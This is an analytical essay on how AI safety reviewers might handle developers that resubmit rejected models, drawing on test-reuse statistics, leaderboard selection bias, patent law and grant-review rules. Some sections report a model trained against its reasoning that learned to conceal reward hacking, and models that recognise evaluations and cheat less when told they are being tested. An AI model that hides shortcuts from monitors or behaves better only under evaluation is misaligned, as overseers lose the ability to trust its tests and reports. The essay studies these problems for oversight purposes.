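A reviewer can use this argument to calculate how many extra trials are needed if it explains its rejections. Suppose the reviewer reuses one withheld test, whose items the developer has never seen, and reports only "pass" or "fail". The developer stops at its first pass, so the only possible history before the fifth attempt is four failures. There are therefore five possible submissions across the five attempts, and 459 clean trials still keep the total error at 5%, even with the same items every time.

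Suppose the reviewer gives one of ten standard reasons with each failure. There are then 10 possible second submissions, 100 third ones, and so on, for a total of 11,111 over five attempts. Keeping the error at 5% takes 1,225 clean trials, which is still fewer than the 2,295 items in five fresh tests. But a long rejection letter could take so many forms that no practical test would be large enough. If the letter quotes the failed items, the developer can also train on them.

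Reviewers who explain a rejection in detail therefore help an honest developer fix the problem, but they can no longer rely on the test items they discussed to check the fix. They can protect the test by reporting only a "fail", but then the developer has little idea what to fix.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning contests, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. When a team's new submission beats its previous best by a set margin, the Ladder displays the new score. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so the team doesn't see small changes in its score.

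The paper describes an attack that shows why this helps. A team submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The final entry does well on the leaderboard but is no better than guessing on new questions. When the leaderboard reports exact scores, its error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. The Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the square-root term by ten and the Ladder's term by about 1.26.

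The Ladder's guarantee assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer could create a similar problem by taking the same model to several evaluators that share a test. The guarantee also assumes that the test items are a random sample from a fixed population. Safety testers often look for the worst case instead, as AISI did with jailbreaks, and real attackers change their methods.

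Reusing a test does not always do much damage. Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions and found little overfitting even with ordinary scoring. They suggest that people who use a test only to check for clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder. But Dwork and colleagues report that rescoring Kaggle entries on unused data frequently shows significant overfitting. How close a developer comes to the mathematical worst case depends on how hard it works to raise its score.

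### Picking the best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It published scores only for models that companies released, so an AI company could test many variants privately and let the public see only the best one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4.

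Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates quality even if the models being scored are identical. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model on a leaderboard twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is true, but selection exploits this kind of noise. LMArena puts the gain from selection at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new users vote.

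The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. With normally distributed errors, the best of 50 identical models should score about 2.25 standard deviations too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5. The margins of error in Singh and colleagues' experiment were around 21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation was nearer 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points. More votes would reduce both the noise and the gain.

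LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the selection bias. A safety reviewer can remove it the same way, by retesting the chosen version on new items. LMArena also promised that, for companies testing more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. But the programmer Simon Willison complained that an earlier reply from the Arena did not address the main point, that companies could leave their other scores unpublished. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

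The paper's training experiment is more worrying for safety review, because new test questions wouldn't have exposed the problem. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of the training data came from the Arena, then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
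|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model got much better at the kind of question the Arena's users ask, but no better at general knowledge. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the gain may not carry over to the live site. But many safety tests also use fixed questions and AI judges. If a reviewer writes new items in the same style as the old ones, a model trained on that style can still do well on them.

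### Training a model to satisfy the check

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a Gemini model's written reasoning, and the model learned to keep quiet about its reward hacking. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

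Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that a reviewer would have missed by relying on the reasoning rose from about one in nine at the start of training to more than one in three by the end. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions also became more frequent, so unmentioned shortcuts probably became about four times as common.

The earlier calculations assumed that an unsafe model always has a 5% chance of passing, but training against a check can raise that chance. With the repair that has an even chance of making an unsafe model safe, a pass left a 3.6% chance that the model was still unsafe. If the same training also teaches models that remain unsafe to pass half the time, that 3.6% becomes 27%. In both cases, the reviewer sees the same record of a failure, a repair and a pass.

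One small run shows that a developer can weaken a check by accident, though not how often this happens. A reviewer should therefore ask which tests and monitors the developer used in training, as well as which ones the model passed.

### Models that recognise tests

A withheld test protects against a model that has learned the items, but not against one that can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing it does in a simulation has consequences.

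Models often have the information they would need to tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity in six models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. A simple classifier using that activity to tell the two apart scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

A model may have this information without using it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study of 25 models, in which the rate of complying with requests differed between conditions by more than one percentage point for only five models. Other researchers added statements such as "this is a test" to the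 reasoning of open-weight models or removed them, and this changed the answers little or not at all.

That evidence is less reassuring about what models leave out of their written reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), knowledge about evaluations gained in training may make a model behave more safely even if it never mentions being tested. This matters for resubmissions because a developer may train the next version on material that describes the reviewer's objections and methods.

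Newer models may also be more sensitive to being told that they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating, then added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. A reviewer who had objected to the 34% and then saw 7% on a resubmission would probably credit the developer with a fix, even though only one line of the prompt had changed.

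The result comes from a few days' work in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a second observation supports it. Across a wider set of these temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaws in the grader on an ordinary programming task, and peralice thought the two models were about equally prone to this kind of cheating.

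Anthropic measures whether its models recognize tests, but outsiders can't tell how much this recognition changes the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's test transcripts, reviewers with access to its internal activity judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. As cheema complains, the card barely estimates whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

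*A Calibrated Instrument* reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. More trials of the same kind wouldn't have solved this, because even 459 clean trials can only show that the failure rate is probably low in situations that resemble the test. A model that recognises the test may behave differently everywhere else.

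## What earlier statements should commit a developer to

A developer can also improve its chances by changing its argument. To get one model accepted, it might tell a reviewer that a safeguard is essential, then call the same safeguard unnecessary in the next submission. American patent law has two doctrines for reversals like this. Prosecution history estoppel stops applicants from recovering what they gave up to get a patent, whether or not they were honest. Under inequitable conduct, a court can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deceived the patent office to get it.

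### Giving up ground to win a patent

A patent application contains claims, which describe what others may not make, use or sell without permission. An examiner compares the claims with earlier inventions, and applicants often narrow a claim to overcome a rejection. Lawyers call this exchange patent prosecution.

Under the doctrine of equivalents, a product outside the wording of a patent's claims still infringes if it differs from the invention only in insubstantial ways. Otherwise a copier could avoid infringement by changing one trivial detail. Estoppel prevents patent owners from using this doctrine to take back what they conceded to the examiner.

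The Congressional Research Service's *Patent Law*, a 2002 briefing, gives the example of an applicant who claims a plastic-topped table with metal legs. The examiner finds an earlier plastic-topped table with rigid metal legs, so the applicant narrows the claim to metal legs that fold into two parts, and gets the patent. If a competitor then sells a table with rigid metal legs, the patent owner can't argue that rigid legs are equivalent to folding ones.

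Legs that fold into three parts are a harder case. The original claim to "metal legs" covered them and the narrowed claim doesn't, but the examiner never objected to them.

The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Festo* (2002). Festo owned patents on conveyor devices in which magnets link a piston inside a cylinder to a sleeve outside it. It had added details to its claims, including a pair of sealing rings and a magnetisable sleeve. A competitor's device had one sealing ring and a sleeve that wasn't magnetisable. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled that an owner who narrows part of a claim loses all equivalents for that part. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "complete bar".

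Instead, the justices held that narrowing a claim to meet any requirement of patent law creates a presumption that the owner gave up the equivalent in dispute. The owner has to rebut it. *Festo v. Shoketsu* (2024) lists the circumstances in which an owner can do so:

- nobody could have foreseen the equivalent at the time
- the reason for the amendment has only a tangential relation to the equivalent
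- for some other reason, nobody could reasonably have expected the applicant to describe the equivalent

The table's owner couldn't call a third fold unforeseeable, but it could argue that it narrowed the claim to avoid rigid legs, which has little to do with the number of folds.

Courts have kept these exceptions narrow. When Festo's case returned to the Federal Circuit, the judges rejected its arguments on the second and third exceptions and sent the first back for evidence, according to WilmerHale's *New Festo Decision Focuses on Foreseeability of Equivalents*. Lorman (2007) describes a later ruling in the same dispute, under which an alternative counts as foreseeable if people in the field knew it existed, even if nobody knew it would suit the purpose.

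A patent owner can even lose the right to rely on equivalents for a claim it never changed. Knobbe Martens' *Colibri Heart Valve LLC v. Medtronic CoreValve, LLC* explains that Colibri, a maker of heart valves, applied for two closely related claims on a method of implanting them. It kept the claim that involved "pushing" the valve out and cancelled the other. *Federal Circuit Expands Prosecution History Estoppel to Simple Claim Cancellations* (Crouch, 2025) reports that the cancellation alone stopped Colibri from relying on equivalents of the claim it had kept, and that Colibri therefore lost the $106 million verdict it had won.

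Two further details of patent law are useful for AI review. Applicants can give up some of a patent's coverage through an argument to the examiner, even if they amend nothing. And if the record doesn't show why an applicant narrowed a claim, courts presume that it did so to get the patent, so an applicant gains nothing by leaving a change unexplained.

### Telling two agencies different things

Abbott, which makes glucose test strips for people with diabetes, filed a patent application in 1984 that was repeatedly rejected over the next thirteen years. In 1997 it made a new argument, that its sensor could test whole blood without a protective membrane. One of its own earlier patents undermined this argument, because it described such a membrane as used "optionally, but preferably" on live blood. Abbott's patent attorney and research director told the American patent office that a skilled reader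 wouldn't have understood this to mean the membrane was optional. They didn't mention that in 1995 Abbott's European lawyers had told the European Patent Office the opposite, calling the same passage "unequivocally clear" and explaining that the membrane was optional.

A trial court held the new patent unenforceable because Abbott hadn't disclosed its European statements. In the Federal Circuit's *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011), the judges set that finding aside and told the trial court to reconsider it under a stricter test. Someone accusing a patent owner of inequitable conduct now has to prove two things separately:

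- **Intent.** The applicant knew about the information, knew that it was material, and deliberately withheld it to deceive the office. Negligence isn't enough, and deceit must be the single most reasonable inference from the evidence.
- **Materiality.** The office would not have allowed the claim if it had known.

Strong evidence on one point can't make up for weak evidence on the other. The court made an exception for egregious acts, such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit. These count as material even without proof that they changed the result.

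The court tightened the test because the old one had encouraged too many accusations of deceit and too much disclosure. Deceit about a single claim makes the whole patent unenforceable, and sometimes related patents too, a remedy one judge had called the "atomic bomb" of patent law. Defendants therefore had a strong incentive to allege deceit, and by one estimate they did so in 80% of infringement cases. Applicants who feared the accusation sent examiners far too much material. The government told the court of one submission with nine hundred references and no indication of which ones mattered.

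The judges also refused to adopt the patent office's disclosure rule, Rule 56, which treats information as material if it "refutes, or is inconsistent with" a position the applicant takes. Applicants still have to follow Rule 56, but breaking it is no longer enough to make a patent unenforceable.

The drug company Hospira met the new test in the Federal Circuit's *Belcher Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. Hospira, Inc.* (2021). Belcher had applied to the FDA to sell an adrenaline injection and described a pH range of 2.8 to 3.3 as "old" because an existing product used it. Belcher first proposed a more acidic process, then went back to the old range to avoid delaying approval. Meanwhile, it applied for a patent. When the examiner pointed to an earlier application covering a pH of 2.2 to 5.0, Belcher replied that the range from 2.8 to 3.3 was "critical" and had unexpected benefits, and the examiner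 allowed the patent for that reason.

Belcher's chief science officer, Darren Rubin, had worked on both applications and knew that tests of a competitor's product had found a pH within the supposedly critical range. He testified that he had considered the product irrelevant because it contained extra adrenaline to make up for losses in storage. The trial judge didn't believe him, and the Federal Circuit upheld the finding of deceit.

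Belcher lost the patent because Rubin withheld information about the competitor's product, not simply because the company contradicted itself. The company's statements to the FDA helped to prove that he withheld it deliberately. An AI reviewer who finds a similar contradiction has good reason to ask questions, but shouldn't assume that the developer lied.

### The argument for a similar rule in AI review

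Suppose a reviewer will accept a chatbot only if it gives useful answers to at most 0.5% of dangerous requests. The model answers 2% of them, but a monitor blocks nine in ten of those answers. That leaves 0.2%, and the reviewer accepts the submission. Six months later the developer submits an updated model without the monitor, which it now calls unnecessary. The argument for holding the developer to its earlier position has four premises and a conclusion:

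1. The reviewer accepted the first submission because of the monitor.
2. The monitor can't be both necessary and unnecessary for the same system under the same conditions. Either something relevant has changed, or one of the developer's statements is wrong.
3. The developer is better placed than the reviewer to find out which, and can do so more cheaply.
4. If the developer doesn't have to explain, it can take whichever position suits each submission, and the reviewer may accept a model on an argument that the developer's own earlier evidence contradicts.
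5. So the earlier position should stand until the developer justifies the change.

The first premise is easy to check in this example, because the original model would have failed without the monitor. If the model had answered only 0.3% of dangerous requests by itself, the reviewer would have accepted it anyway, and the developer could drop the monitor without undermining the earlier decision. *Therasense* similarly requires that the withheld information would have changed the result. Reviewers can make the premise easier to check later by recording, when they accept a model, which safeguards they relied on.

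The second premise applies only if the system and conditions are the same, and an updated model may be different. If retraining has cut the share of dangerous requests it answers to 0.3%, for example, the model passes without the monitor. If the share is still 2%, removing the monitor makes useful answers to dangerous requests ten times as common and puts the model at four times the limit. The developer would then have to justify a looser limit separately.

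The third premise is weaker than it looks, because developers often can't explain why their models behave as they do. But a developer can still run the tests with the monitor switched off and report the result, which in this example matters more than anything the developer says about its reasons.

This argument only puts the burden of proof on the developer. It would bind the developer to its earlier statements permanently only if reviewers couldn't tell a good justification from a bad one. Sometimes they can't, for instance when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. That isn't true in general, and a reviewer who can never judge new evidence shouldn't accept the first submission either.

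### Three objections

#### Less candour

Developers may tell reviewers less if anything they say could bind them later. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of the complete bar in patent law similarly predicted that applicants would refuse amendments, argue with examiners instead, and appeal more often. The Supreme Court rejected the complete bar, so nobody found out how far these predictions would have come true, but the incentives are plausible.

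In response to the order against Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had found, though it thought the finding was minor. Under a strict rule like the one in *Colibri*, officials could treat the classifier as a concession that the behaviour was dangerous. That would give a company in the same position a reason to keep arguing instead of adding a safeguard. Because Anthropic stated its view at the time, it wouldn't contradict itself by later proposing to remove the classifier. It would still need to show that the officials who relied on the classifier could do without it.

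A narrower rule would discourage candour less. It could cover the claims a developer uses to win acceptance, but not tentative concerns, early test results or answers to exploratory questions. A developer that reports its own mistake should also be treated better than one whose mistake the reviewer finds. Nobody is safer if, for example, a company keeps claiming that its monitor catches 90% of dangerous answers after discovering that it catches 60%.

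A rule against omissions can lead to excessive disclosure, as *Therasense* shows. If reviewers punish developers for every missing document, developers may submit thousands of pages, making the one that matters hard to find.

#### Evidence that goes out of date

A claim about an AI model can become outdated within months, whereas adrenaline behaved the same way in 2014 as in 2012. For example, OpenAI's Astra refused many more requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests than GPT-5.6 Sol had. A monitor that was essential for one model may be redundant for the next, and a redundant monitor can become essential if the new model is more capable.

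The exceptions in *Festo* wouldn't help a developer much here. AI developers know that retraining might improve refusals, so under the 2007 ruling an improvement would probably count as foreseeable even if nobody had known whether retraining would work. A developer that retrained its model would then remain bound by its old position. An AI reviewer should judge the model on current evidence, even if the improvement was foreseeable.

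New evidence can justify a developer's change of position. But if the model, its deployment conditions and the test results are all the same, and the developer has only stopped calling the monitor essential, it has reframed its argument without new evidence.

#### Evasive drafting

Lawyers would presumably respond by making every claim as vague as possible. A developer might write that its monitor "may contribute to risk reduction alongside other measures", which would be consistent with almost anything it said later. In *Festo*, the competitor warned that applicants could manipulate the record similarly by describing an amendment as a clarification when it narrowed the claim.

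Reviewers can remove most of the benefit of vague claims by giving no credit for a claim that commits the developer to nothing. They can also ask a standard question about each safeguard, such as whether the submission would still meet the limit without it and by what margin. An answer such as "No, the rate would be 2%" is hard to reinterpret later. This works only if reviewers reject vague answers, which may be difficult for an evaluator that needs the developer's invitation to return.

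Even precise wording won't prevent every dispute. Festo's case reached the Federal Circuit by 1995, and the court was still ruling on it in 2007. Reviewers may have only weeks with a model, so they can't copy a procedure that allows twelve years of argument about exceptions.

### Binding the developer or asking for an explanation

Strict commitment bars a developer from abandoning a position that it used to win acceptance. A duty to explain allows the change if the developer identifies the earlier position, says what has changed, and provides evidence. The two rules would apply as follows to the developer that wants to drop its monitor.

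| Situation | Strict commitment | Duty to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining has made the monitor redundant | Monitor stays | Monitor can go once new tests confirm this |
| Only the argument has changed | Monitor stays | Monitor stays |
| The original tests exaggerated the danger | Monitor stays | Developer shows the error, and the reviewer checks what else relied on those tests |
| The developer gives a convincing but false explanation | Monitor stays | Reviewer may wrongly let it go |

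Strict commitment does better only in the last row, and it also keeps safeguards that no longer help. That can mean blocking harmless requests and spending money that could pay for a better safeguard. The duty to explain is the better general rule, provided the reviewer tests the explanation on cases the developer hasn't seen.

A developer should be held more strictly to its promises than to its factual claims. If a factual claim such as "Without the monitor, the model would answer 2% of dangerous requests" turns out to be wrong, the developer should correct it. "We will run the monitor on all traffic" is a promise about the developer's own conduct, so the developer should keep it until the reviewer agrees to a change, even if the developer thinks it has a good reason to stop.

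The penalty for an unexplained reversal can be mild. The reviewer can set the new argument aside and treat the old objection or condition as still in force, without proving that anyone meant to deceive. The court in *Therasense* made intent hard to prove because proving it has severe consequences. Fining or banning the developer would call for a similarly demanding test.

### What the proposed false-statement rules cover

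The FRONTIER Act would require AI developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. In the July 2026 text of the bill on Representative Trahan's website, section 4(e) forbids a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, about anything the report must cover. That includes the model's intended use, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results of those assessments. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

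Because the ban covers false impressions, it could apply to some repackaging, such as a report in which every sentence is true but the selection of results misleads. It would seldom apply to a reversal, because a developer could sincerely and reasonably call its monitor essential in January and unnecessary in July. Section 4(e) also applies only to the published report, not to a private safety case or what the developer tells a reviewer in a meeting.

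Section 4(b)(2) of the bill comes closer to a duty to explain. It requires a large developer that makes a material change to its risk-management framework to publish a justification within thirty days. But this requirement covers the framework, not claims about a particular model, and the section sets no standard for a good justification.

The largest developers would also have to tell the Commerce Department how they are responding to an independent evaluator's findings. They could be fined for a material misrepresentation or omission in that report, with no exception for good faith. If the evaluator later determines that a statement in the report is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading, it must notify the department and the developer within seven days. This is a useful way to catch outdated statements, but it relies on the evaluator to notice them, since the developer has no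 matching duty to report them.

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes a ban on "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about required evaluations, required disclosures, and whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Developers would certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks, and would face civil penalties for material misrepresentation. The proposal has no separate good-faith exception, and it isn't clear whether a misleading statement must also be intentional.

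Anthropic's proposed rules for system cards deal with the monitor more directly. A developer would have to publish a card when it releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than those on an earlier model of similar or greater ability. The card would have to summarise how the release changes the risk assessment compared with the developer's earlier public analyses. A developer that dropped its monitor from a new model would therefore have to address the change in public. The card would not have to compare the release with what the developer had told reviewers privately, and the proposal doesn't clearly cover a monitor that the developer switches off after release.

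Neither proposal expressly requires a developer to tell one evaluator what it has told another. Patent examiners missed Abbott's and Belcher's contradictions because neither company told them what it had said elsewhere. Rule 56 is closer to what an AI safety reviewer needs, because it covers information that is merely inconsistent with the applicant's position.

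## How many attempts to allow

A developer that has to explain its changes of position can still resubmit every month with a new version and a new explanation. No published rule for AI review limits how often a developer can resubmit. The US patent office tried to limit repeat applications in 2007, but a court blocked the limit. The US National Institutes of Health limited resubmissions of grant applications in 2009 and largely dropped the limit five years later.

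### The argument for a limit

A developer earns most of a model's revenue after release, so it will normally respond to an objection by trying again if another attempt takes little effort. Rewriting a safety case might take a few people a few days, while a fix can require new training and may make the product worse, as when Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests. The developer will therefore be tempted to try rewriting first. Meanwhile, the reviewers have other work and may read the fifth version of an argument less carefully than the first. If the developer can keep resubmitting until the reviewers tire, it will get approval whether or not the model is safe.

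The premise about profit is hard to dispute. The premise that fixing a model is harder than rewriting the submission is only sometimes true, since some fixes are quick, such as OpenAI's for ChatGPT Agent. When fixing is as easy as rewriting, extra attempts may lead to more fixes. The premise about tired reviewers needs evidence, but an unsafe model can also pass a repeated test by luck when reviewers are alert.

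### The argument against one

Reviewers make mistakes, as the FDA did with its injury figures for flibanserin, and if attempts are capped, a mistaken rejection uses up one of the developer's attempts. In Sacks and colleagues' study, 16 of the 222 drugs that the FDA eventually approved needed at least three reviews, so a limit of two would have kept them off the market.

Repeated review can also make a system safer. A limit of three rounds might have ended AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards before jailbreaks became harder to find.

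A limit would also affect when developers ask for a review. If Apollo's advice against deploying the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 had used up one of two permitted attempts, Anthropic would have had a good reason not to share the snapshot with reviewers. Developers would do more of their testing in private and bring reviewers a finished model shortly before launch, when changes are hardest to make. A developer on its last attempt would also have more to lose by disclosing a defect that the reviewer had missed.

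A strict cap is certain to have these drawbacks, while its benefit depends on whether reviewers give in to persistent applicants. Patent examiners have dealt with such applicants for much longer than AI reviewers have.

### Rejections that are never final

After a "final rejection" from an American patent examiner, the applicant can pay a fee to reopen the same application through a request for continued examination. The applicant can also file a continuation, a new application that relies on the original description and keeps its filing date. The examination then starts again, possibly with a different examiner, and the applicant can repeat this indefinitely.

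*Ending Abuse of Patent Continuations* (Lemley and Moore, 2003) studied all 2,224,379 patents issued from 1976 to 2000 and found that 23% relied on at least one earlier application. In the most extreme case, a patent of the inventor Jerome Lemelson drew on 21 related applications and took more than 44 years to issue. Lemelson regularly rewrote his claims to cover technology that others had developed in the meantime.

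Lemley and Moore suspect that applicants can wear examiners down. At the time, examiners got credit for their first response to an application and for finally disposing of it, and if an applicant kept refiling, only a grant would do that. Examiners spent an average of 18 hours on an application, spread over about two years. A second examination should be quicker because the examiner already knows the invention, but continuations took 1.86 years on average, only 36 days less than original applications. Staff turnover and heavy caseloads may explain this. An AI evaluator that loses its staff or notes between attempts would also save little time on resubmissions.

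Patents based on continuations made up 52% of those that went to court, more than twice their share of all patents. Companies have most reason to keep refiling for valuable inventions, and valuable patents are also the ones worth suing over, so we can't conclude from this that examiners gave in to repeated filings.

Applicants may also refile for innocent reasons, such as a badly drafted claim. About 80% of continuations follow an application that has already produced a patent, according to USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), the patent office's latest general fee revision. The number of continuations therefore greatly overstates how often applicants are fighting a rejection. Lemley and Moore suggested milder remedies than abolishing continuations, including a time limit on broadening claims and a defence for people who had independently invented the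 same thing before the applicant claimed it.

*Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2015) provides stronger evidence that repeat filing affects decisions. Nearly 40% of the office's backlog of more than 600,000 applications were repeat filings. An office that can't reject anyone for good can reduce such a backlog by granting more patents. Frakes and Wasserman predicted that the office would do this mainly when it was short of money, and mainly in fields where rejected applicants tend to refile.

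They tested the prediction on records of 4.7 million applications, comparing fields with many repeat filings, such as software and medical instruments, with fields with few, such as furniture and clothing. In the early 1990s the difference in grant rates between the two groups stayed about the same. Then the office's finances worsened, and between 1994 and 1995 the difference grew by about eleven percentage points in favour of the fields with many repeat filings. By 2008 it was about sixteen points above its 1991 level.

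The comparison removes the effect of anything that raised grant rates equally in every field, but it can't fully rule out a change in the applications themselves. In 1995 a new rule on how long patents last set off a rush to file, and some fields may have responded more than others. Frakes and Wasserman checked for changes in patent law and in the mix of applications, and still concluded that the office was granting too many patents. Their data support a narrower version of the premise about tired reviewers, in which examiners give in when they have too much work and no other way to close a case.

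### The limits of 2007

In January 2006 the patent office proposed requiring anyone who filed a second continuation or request for continued examination to show why the new amendment, argument or evidence "could not have been submitted" earlier, according to Patently-O's *Patent Office Proposes Sweeping Changes to Examination Rules (Comments Welcome)* (2006). The final rules, from August 2007, were looser. Zuhn (2009) explains that an applicant could file two continuations and one request for continued examination per family of related applications before having to justify any more.

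Triantafyllos Tafas, an inventor of robotic microscopes, and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline sued the patent office over the rules. A trial court first stopped the rules from taking effect and then held that the office had exceeded its powers, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009). In March 2009 a divided panel of the Federal Circuit agreed that the limit on continuations conflicted with the patent statute (Mondaq, *In a Split Panel Decision Federal Circuit Upholds the Invalidity*). The panel set aside the ruling against the limit on requests for continued examination and sent that question back to the trial court.

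The office withdrew the rules, so nobody found out whether they would have reduced weak applications or led applicants to file appeals instead. Frakes and Wasserman have since proposed a new limit on repeat applications. The lawsuit does show that an agency needs clear legal authority before it can turn repeat applicants away. AI evaluators that work by agreement can include a limit in the terms, but a developer can refuse to sign.

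### Charging more for each attempt

The patent office can set its own fees, and since 2013 it has charged more for a second request for continued examination than for the first. Since January 2025, the first request has cost $1,500, less than half of what the office spends on it. Each later request costs $2,860, somewhat more than the office spends on it.

The higher fee seems to have changed little. Requests for continued examination made up about 30% of all filings (requests plus ordinary applications) in 2011 and 29% in 2018. They fell to 23% by 2022, but USPTO doubts that the fee was responsible, because the share had hardly moved in the years just after the higher fee was introduced. The office proposed an even higher fee for third and later requests, then dropped the idea after public criticism. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that requests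 have risen sharply, partly because the office has reduced its backlog of new applications.

The 2025 rates also introduced surcharges for late continuations. These filings had helped triple the annual number of continuations, from about 40,000 in 2010 to 122,800 in 2022. An applicant pays $2,700 for filing more than six years after the earliest related application, and $4,000 after nine years. Because the surcharge depends on elapsed time, someone who refiles five times in the first year pays none of it. The office designed it to recover costs from patents that will expire before their owners have paid all the renewal fees, so it isn't a good test of whether fees can discourage persistence.

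### One revision at the NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, used to let scientists revise a rejected grant application twice. From January 2009 it allowed only one revision, after which a scientist had to propose a substantially different project. The NIH wanted to fund good projects sooner. Reviewers had seemed to favour applications on their last permitted attempt over equally good ones that could still be resubmitted.

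In April 2014 the NIH relaxed the rule. Scientists still get only one formal revision, but if it fails they can submit the same idea again as a new application. As funding tightened, good projects had been rejected twice, and scientists complained that they had to abandon productive lines of research. The rule was particularly hard on people early in their careers, who had few other projects.

The NIH also stopped checking whether a new application resembled a rejected one. That spared its staff some difficult judgements, but scientists can now reapply indefinitely. A new application is not allowed to include a reply to the earlier reviews, so the next reviewers also lose the easiest way to see what has changed.

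AI safety reviewers should be cautious about copying either decision. Grant applicants compete for a fixed budget, and a good project can fail because others were slightly better. A safe AI model doesn't have to outperform other models to pass a safety review, so the NIH's main reason for relaxing its limit applies less strongly. The queueing problem could still arise, because a reviewer who knows a developer has one attempt left may hesitate to reject a model permanently.

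### Two models of persistence

Economists and computer scientists have modelled applicants who keep trying. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the models differ in what the reviewer remembers. In Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), persistence doesn't make approved products any worse, whereas in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2022), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, it lets in work below the intended standard.

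#### When all the evidence counts

Henry and Ottaviani imagine a company that pays for research on a product until it wins approval or gives up. The company and the regulator see the same results, and both update their estimate of the chance that the product is good. Call the starting estimate q, the level at which the regulator approves S, and the lower level at which the company gives up s. If evidence arrives in small steps, the chance of approval is

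(q − s) / (S − s)

Suppose a reviewer starts out 70% confident that an AI model is safe and approves at 95%, while the developer gives up if confidence falls to 20%. The chance of approval is (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 67%. If the developer never gives up, it rises to 74%. Persistence gets more models approved, but 5% of the approved models are unsafe in both cases, because the reviewer counts every bad result along with the good ones.

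The applicant still has an advantage if it decides when the research ends, because it will stop as soon as the regulator is barely willing to approve, even if more research would be useful. The regulator can commit to a stricter standard in advance, but a standard that is too strict makes companies abandon good products early. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society does best by leaving the applicant in control. That argument is weaker for AI, where another round of testing usually costs much less than another drug trial.

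#### When every attempt starts afresh

Zhang and colleagues study academic conferences, which often review a resubmitted paper without knowing that another panel has rejected it. In each round an author can submit to a prestigious conference or settle for a lesser venue that accepts everything. Let the lesser venue be worth 1 to the author and the conference V. Let P be the paper's chance of acceptance in one round, and η the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one round later. An author who keeps submitting until the paper gets in can expect

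V × P / (1 − η(1 − P))

This is worth more than settling whenever

P > (1 − η) / (V − η)

The same formula applies to a developer choosing between a full release and a restricted one that needs no review. If full release is worth ten times as much and each round of delay reduces a release's value by 10%, the developer should keep resubmitting whenever its chance of approval per attempt is above 0.1/9.1, or 1.1%. If the reviewer disregards earlier failures and makes independent errors each time, every model above that threshold will eventually be approved.

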